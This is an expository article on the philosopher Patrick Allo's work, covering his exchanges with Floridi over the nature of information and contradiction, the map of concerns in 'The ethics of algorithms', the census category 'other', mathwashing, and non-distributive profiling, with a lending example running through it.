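Allo also brought together Floridi's critics as guest editor of a 2010 special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy*. Wiley-Blackwell republished it as a book, *Putting information first* (Allo, 2011), with eight essays, a reply by Floridi and an epilogue by the American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum.

The Philosophie.ch bibliography dates the book to 2010, but the British Library and the University of Patras catalogue it under 2011. The later date is almost certainly right, since PhilPeople gives 22 April 2011, and 2010 is the year of the journal issue from which the book reprints Allo's introduction.

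Allo's introduction presents the philosophy of information as a way of doing philosophy, not just a branch of it with information as its subject. He answers two common misconceptions, which concern the field's scope and its ambition. The range of the essays supports him on scope:

- Sherrilyn Roush writes on the value of knowledge, and Vincent Hendricks on how knowledge passes between people and on pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think.
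- Selmer Bringsjord discusses a test for self-consciousness that Floridi had proposed as a challenge to artificial intelligence.
- Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, and separately Fred Adams, examine Floridi's account of semantic information.
- Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute write on abstraction in computer science, and Otávio Bueno on structuralism, the view that structures are more basic than objects.
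- Richard Volkman argues that information ethics has to begin with virtue ethics.

Scarantino and Piccinini attack Floridi most directly, in *Information Without Truth*. They reject the veridicality thesis because the main notions of information in cognitive science and computer science allow a signal to carry the information that *p* when *p* is false. A scientist explaining how an animal responds to a false alarm may want to say that the alarm informed the animal of a predator. Floridi could reply that the alarm carried only meaningful content, and reserve the word "information" for true content. That would protect his theory of knowledge, but it would not show that cognitive scientists should change their vocabulary. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, later argued along similar lines that the thesis is false if information is to help explain human cognition.

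Adams contrasts Floridi's logic with Dretske's theory, on which information depends on a reliable connection between a signal and what it is about. Dretske held that someone can have the information that *p*, and know that *p* implies *q*, without having the information that *q*. For example, a zoo visitor can see that an animal is a zebra without getting the information that it isn't a cleverly painted mule. KTB rules this out. Allo replied in 2011 that Floridi meant his logic to capture only the truth requirement of Dretske's more demanding notion. Floridi (2014) later devoted an article to the principle that rules out Dretske's case, which he called information closure.

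In *The Philosophy of Information*, his reply to the contributors, Floridi looks for points of agreement as well as answering objections. In *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework* (2010), which also contains his reply to Allo, he is less conciliatory with Pieter Adriaans, who had criticised his theory of semantic information in another journal that year. Floridi writes that Adriaans seems to think Newtonian physics is enough to understand a football match. He argues that the mathematical theory of information sets limits that any philosophy of information must respect, as physics does for football, but cannot explain what a message means.

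### Can a contradiction be information?

Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure of content assigns more information to "The bridge is open and not open" than to any consistent report about the bridge, because the contradiction rules out every possibility. Floridi resolves this paradox with the veridicality thesis that information must be true. Since no contradiction is true, contradictions carry no information.

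In *A classical prejudice?*, Allo (2010) questions the assumption that no contradiction is true. Dialetheists, such as Graham Priest, hold that some are. Their standard example is the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Dialetheists accept that it is both. The resulting contradiction is then true, so it meets Floridi's condition for being information.

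Floridi would need what Allo calls the non-falsity thesis, that information cannot be false, to exclude contradictory information. In classical logic, this thesis adds nothing to the veridicality thesis, that information must be true, because whatever is true is not false. But a dialetheist, who thinks that some sentences are both true and false, can accept the veridicality thesis without accepting the non-falsity thesis. Allo does not need to show that there are true contradictions, only that the veridicality thesis is compatible with them and gives no reason by itself to rule out contradictory information.

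Floridi praises the argument and accepts that the two views might be compatible, though he is not a dialetheist himself. He imagines a badly designed vending machine in which some parts work to release a drink while others work to hold it back. The customer never observes a contradiction, only a machine that delivers no cans or too many. The machine may also work perfectly while the customer has a contradictory idea of how it works. Floridi agrees with Allo that nothing in the world forces people's descriptions to be consistent, and he thinks inconsistent ones are probably the norm.

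Floridi objects that Allo treats the practical case for consistency as secondary. People use information to build and change things as well as to describe them. A vending machine built from a contradictory blueprint will malfunction, and a chef who hears that a guest is and is not a vegetarian cannot plan the meal. Floridi therefore does not see consistency as just another virtue, like elegance or simplicity. He concludes that inconsistent information may make sense as a description but has no value as a guide to action.

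This is a good reason to avoid contradictions, but it doesn't refute Allo's argument. The chef's message is useless, but it might still be information. To exclude it by definition, Floridi has to add the non-falsity thesis or assume that no contradiction is true. Allo later adopted a practical standard close to Floridi's, judging logics by the purposes they serve. He uses it, however, to defend logics that tolerate contradictions, since people who share a database cannot always keep it consistent.

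### Relevance

Floridi defines knowledge as relevant information that is accounted for, because a person can be informed of many things that do not matter to them. This definition needs a theory of relevance, which Floridi (2008) gives in *Understanding Epistemic Relevance*. He measures how relevant information is to an agent by how accurately it answers a question, given how likely the agent is to ask that question. News that a bridge is closed is highly relevant to a driver heading there, who would probably ask about it, and hardly relevant to someone on another continent.

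In *Relevant Information and Relevant Questions*, a comment on Floridi's chapter on the subject, Allo (2014) identifies several problems with this analysis and proposes an improvement. He ends with more general remarks on bounded rationality and on how people's need to ask the right questions relates to their ability to do so. He was already interested in bounded rationality eight years earlier, when he reviewed the volume in memory of Herbert Simon.

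That ability matters to a theory like Floridi's. A patient who has never heard that two of her medicines interact is unlikely to ask about it, even though the interaction is highly relevant to her. Floridi can take into account the questions she might ask in other circumstances, such as after reading the leaflet, but he then has to choose those circumstances without relying on a prior idea of what is relevant to her.

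### A shared textbook

Allo and Floridi also belong to the π Research Network, a group of seventeen who wrote *The Philosophy of Information: a Simple Introduction*. The Society for the Philosophy of Information publishes the book free of charge as the main text for an undergraduate course. It contains no original research and requires no earlier courses in logic, epistemology or ethics. Not everyone in the group accepts Floridi's theory. Nir Fresco, a member, and Michaelis Michael called the veridicality thesis false. The group also includes Mariarosaria Taddeo, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the ethics of algorithms with Allo and Floridi.

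## How did Allo come to study data and algorithms, and what does he argue?

Allo's move from logic to algorithms began with his Oxford fellowship project, "The logics of information visualisation", in which he set out to use logic to develop the theory of charts that data scientists lacked. According to CORDIS, the theory would describe how information passes from the data to the chart's reader and explain what a designer gives up by choosing one design over another.

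Allo also wanted to explain how charts mislead, which would require an account of misinformation and of fallacious reasoning from computer-generated images. For example, if a bar chart compares two schools with pass rates of 88% and 90%, and its vertical axis starts at 87%, one bar is three times as tall as the other. A hurried reader draws a false conclusion even though every number on the chart is correct. Floridi's requirement that information be true doesn't explain how this happens.

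CORDIS lists four papers from the project *The logics of information visualisation*. "Hard and soft logical information" and "A Constructionist Philosophy of Logic" are about logic, while "The ethics of algorithms" and "The Meaning of 'Other' in Classifications" are about data and algorithms. None of the titles is about charts, so the list is better evidence that the project changed subject than that it produced a finished theory of visualisation. Allo also continued to publish on logic, as both logic papers came out in 2017, a year after "The ethics of algorithms".

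### "The ethics of algorithms"

In *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), Brent Mittelstadt, Allo, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Sandra Wachter and Floridi reviewed what scholars had written on the subject, proposed a map for organising the debate and identified areas that needed more work. The map is based on how an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, which then leads to an action that affects people. Three of the map's six concerns are about the evidence, two are about the effects, and the sixth, traceability, applies to the whole process.

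Suppose a lender's software turns down Ruth's application for a loan because people with similar spending records have often failed to repay.

| Concern | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Her spending correlates with default but may not cause it, and the score is only a probability. |
| Inscrutable evidence | Neither Ruth nor the clerk can find out how her spending led to the score. |
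| Misguided evidence | The lender's records say nothing about how people it turned down in the past would have repaid. |
| Unfair outcomes | The software turns down far more people from one district than from others. |
| Transformative effects | Customers start avoiding certain shops to protect their scores, and staff come to think of applicants as scores. |
| Traceability | If the refusal was a mistake, it is hard to find its cause or to say whether the lender, the developer or the data supplier is responsible. |

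The map is useful because these complaints need different remedies. If the lender published its formula, Ruth could see how it calculated her score, but the records behind the formula would still be just as incomplete. The map doesn't settle what to do when remedies conflict, for instance if the most accurate formula is also the hardest to explain.

No available source identifies Allo's share of the work on *The ethics of algorithms*. Oxford's record of the paper describes each contributor it lists only as "Author". Allo's name comes second of five, after Mittelstadt's, but conventions for ordering authors differ too much between fields for this to show what he did. The map should therefore be credited to all five.

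Others soon used the map. The paper by Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues has been translated into Spanish. *Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns*, a study of a year's articles in leading British newspapers, sorts them using the map's terms for inscrutable evidence, misguided evidence, unfair outcomes and transformative effects. It describes the framework as widely cited and suggests that the concerns the newspapers discussed were limited in scope. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, also uses some of the map's vocabulary. Its *Common ethical challenges in AI* describes inconclusive and inscrutable evidence, with traceability as the overarching concern.

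The map predates ChatGPT by six years. It applies better to software that scores or sorts people than to a chatbot that helps someone write an essay, where there may be no single decision to examine.

### The category "other"

Allo's own arguments about data start from a work of art. Rossella Biscotti, a Brussels-based artist, used Jacquard weaving to turn Belgian census data into four large fabrics. Her installation "Other" (2015) shows minority groups and people in leftover categories. For a 2017 exhibition in Mechelen, her team invited Allo to help find a single formal expression for the logic of labels such as "other" and "none of the above". He reflects on the collaboration in *The meaning of ‘other’ in classifications* (2017).

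The Jacquard loom used punched cards, as did the tabulating machines that later processed census returns. Allo thinks punched cards are a good place to study data because they direct attention away from the rhetoric about big data and machine learning, and towards recording, counting and sorting. People trust these operations so much that they rarely examine them.

He divides sorting into two steps. The first is abstraction, for which he cites Floridi's method of levels of abstraction. Someone decides which properties of people to consider, and people who match on those properties become interchangeable. The second, which he calls reification, replaces the people with the category. Analysts then reason about the category as if it were a thing in its own right.

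The census data Biscotti used recorded a person's household position as "other" when the answer to each of four yes-or-no questions was no. Suppose a lodger, a novice in a convent and a boy living with his aunt are all recorded this way. They may have nothing in common except that the form had no box for them. If the census office codes "other" as 10, a computer will put all three in one group because their codes match. The office can then calculate the average income of this group, which the form created, and plan services for it.

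Allo suggests that "other" is, at least sometimes, an empty label that marks missing information, like the 9999 that data scientists enter for a missing value. He sets two conditions for putting people in the same category. Nothing must indicate that they differ in a relevant respect, and there must be positive evidence that they are alike. The lodger and the boy meet the first condition, judging by the data, but not the second.

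Programmers can get this result with NaN ("not a number"), a standard value that does not equal even itself. Allo tried coding "other" as 10 and as NaN in randomly generated data similar to Biscotti's, and drew each category as a bubble sized by its membership. With 10, the people labelled "other" formed categories like everyone else. With NaN, they scattered into a large periphery, because the computer had no positive grounds for grouping them.

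If the data were complete, the two conditions would be equivalent, because people who didn't differ in any recorded respect would be alike in every recorded respect. The conditions differ only when the data leave something open, as situations do in the relevant logic Allo had studied with Mares. He doesn't cite his papers on logic here, but he says that a formal approach can make the idea of a "logic of classification" more explicit and help explore alternatives to the usual one.

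NaN is an imperfect tool because it doesn't equal itself. Taken strictly, this means the lodger isn't in the same category as himself, which is absurd. Allo uses NaN only to simulate the demand for positive evidence. There is also a practical reason to keep "other" as a group, since an official who wants to know how many households the form doesn't describe has to count them together, whether or not they are alike.

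### Mathematics and trust in data science

Critics of data science had examined its data and its software, but Allo thought they had largely ignored its mathematics. In his 2019 chapter, *Do We Need a Critical Evaluation of the Role of Mathematics in Data Science?*, he argues that data ethics needs an independent epistemology of data science, because nobody can deal with the ethical risks of a method without being able to diagnose how it fails as a source of knowledge. For example, if a borrower complains about her score and the lender replies that the mathematics is sound, someone has to be able to assess that reply.

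Allo argues that mathematics can help explain why data science fails as well as why it works. Its part in the successes is clear, since data and code would achieve little without it. But a theorem remains true when a lender misapplies it, so the fault seems to lie with the lender. Allo replies that mathematics also contributes values to data science, and that these can do harm if we take a broad enough view of success and failure. Someone who counts only inaccurate predictions as failures can still blame the data or the user.

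Allo (2018) examines one such value in *Mathematical values and the epistemology of data practices*. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 for words whose rules of use don't settle every possible case. He thought more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture. The word "default" has open texture. If Ruth misses three payments while in hospital and the lender agrees to let her catch up later, people can reasonably disagree about whether she has defaulted.

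The lender's database allows no such disagreement, because the field for default contains either 0 or 1. An algorithm needs this closed texture, since it is a procedure that can run without anyone using judgement. Developers therefore replace the question they care about with a proxy that has a definite answer. In Allo's example, the question is whether a picture shows a cat, and the proxy is whether its pixels match a certain pattern. The aim of a learning algorithm is to find a good enough proxy.

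Allo accepts that algorithms need proxies. The danger is that people who trust the answer to the proxy question will also trust it as an answer to the original question. The lender can show that its software correctly predicts which accounts will have a 1 in the field, and may then dismiss Ruth's objection about what counts as default as if she were disputing the arithmetic. Allo describes this temptation as "false clarity", a phrase from Kees van Deemter's book on vagueness for using imprecise concepts as if they were crisp.

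Statisticians already warn their students that a measurement may not capture what they want to measure. Allo argues that people forget this warning because precision is a virtue in mathematics, so a precise substitute for a messy question looks like an improvement. This is a plausible claim about how people think, but he gives no evidence from data scientists in the essay.

On his Oxford Internet Institute profile page, *Dr Patrick Allo*, he accepts the appeal to mathematics when theorems explain why and when a form of inference is reliable. For example, a theorem might limit the error rate of the lender's score as long as new applicants resemble past ones. That is a good reason to trust the score until the lender starts doing business in another country, where applicants may not resemble them. If the lender still cites the theorem there, it is "mathwashing", using the prestige of mathematics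 to protect a doubtful practice from legitimate objections. Allo contrasts this with mathematical proof, which forces people to state their reasoning openly.

The same page describes a conference panel on these concerns. Most assumptions in statistical models are strictly false, so the statistician Christian Hennig recommended there asking whether the data could make a method give misleading results. The lender would then look for the kinds of applicant whose scores are likely to be wrong, instead of arguing about whether the model is true. Allo makes no proposals about AI safety or regulation in this text, in the 2018 essay or in the commentary on "other".

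The research project that followed, from 2020 to 2023, was meant to supply some of the missing evidence. According to FRIS's *The Epistemology of Data Science*, Allo and his colleagues planned to explain how the authority of mathematics affects trust in data science, and how reflection on mathematical values could counter unreflective attitudes. They also planned to formulate specific conjectures about the link between those values and people's attitudes, and to look for the values in professional discussions and scientific papers. That search could have tested the claims of the 2018 essay, but none of Allo's publications on FRIS has a title indicating that it reports the results.

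FRIS lists "The Interpretability Problem and the Critique of Abstraction(s)", which Allo wrote in 2023, the project's last year. The interpretability problem is that people often cannot understand how a trained model arrives at its outputs. The title connects this problem with abstraction, which he treats as the first step in any classification. Explaining a model also requires abstraction, because nobody can follow all its numerical settings at once, so someone has to choose what to leave out.

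### Profiles that do not fit everyone

A profile attributes a property to a group. It is distributive if every member has the property, as every bachelor is unmarried, and non-distributive if some members lack it. Suppose the lender labels 1,000 people, including Ruth, as high-risk, and 300 of them would default on a loan. If the lender turns down all 1,000, the other 700 lose loans they would have repaid. The usual diagnosis is that non-distributive profiles put people in the wrong category, which makes a more accurate score the obvious remedy.

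Allo argues in *The Epistemology of Non-distributive Profiles* (2020) that this diagnosis gives too much weight to error. He focuses instead on how profiling weakens the profiled person's position as someone who knows and reasons, by creating asymmetries of information, interest and perspective between that person and the profiler.

The lender's case suggests what these might involve. The lender knows the default rate and the records behind the score, and Ruth knows neither. Their interests also differ. Suppose each loan is for €1,000, a repaid loan earns €100 and a default loses the full amount. Lending to all 1,000 people would earn €70,000 from those who repay and lose €300,000 to those who default. The lender does better by refusing everyone, so it has little reason to find out which 700 would have repaid. Ruth cares about one loan, her own. Their perspectives differ too, because the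 lender sees her as one of 1,000 interchangeable applicants, while she sees her own circumstances, including a new job that isn't in the data.

This helps explain why it is so hard for Ruth to contest the label. If the lender claimed that everyone with her spending record defaults, a single person who repaid would refute it. But the lender claims only that 30% default, which allows for 700 of the 1,000 to repay. Even if Ruth could prove that she would repay, that wouldn't show that the lender had made a mistake. Better accuracy would not solve this. If 900 of the 1,000 would default, the other 100 would be in the same position as Ruth, and the lender would be even less inclined to listen to them.

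Some of the asymmetries are more specific to non-distributive profiles than others. An applicant who cannot see the lender's records is at a disadvantage even if the profile is true of everyone it covers. The difference in interests depends more on the kind of profile. If a property holds of every member, a lender that is right about the group is also right about Ruth, but if it holds of only 30%, the lender can be right about the group without ever needing to know about her. Error also still matters, since a score that wrongly turned down 70 people instead of 700 would spare 630 people a refusal. Allo can accept this, since he claims only to give a more balanced assessment of the risks.

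There seem to be no published replies to the article, but other work on profiling bears on its argument. Hinsch (2022), in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a fairness index for profiles and argues that computational profiling may protect fairness better than human judgement, because it avoids human stereotypes and draws on more data. Critics of profiling, including Allo, therefore have to show that software leaves Ruth worse off than a human loan officer would, since the officer also works for the lender and knows things she doesn't. The best evidence would be that she can question an officer and tell him about her new job, if he is free to change his mind.

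*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* is closer to Allo's concern. It examines whether profiling gives rise to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker called epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. Allo's claim about a weakened epistemic position is more modest, because a person can be in such a position without suffering an injustice, as when a patient knows less than her surgeon.

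In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) look beyond the error rate, as Allo does. They argue that profiling evidence in a criminal trial may support a generic hypothesis but is not evidence that the defendant committed the particular crime. If 30% of people who fit some profile smuggle drugs, a court may learn something about people of that kind, but not whether this defendant carried this package. On this view, a court should not convict on a profile, however accurate, because it needs to know about the particular case. The argument applies less directly to lending, because a lender predicts losses across many loans and can profit without establishing anything about Ruth in particular.
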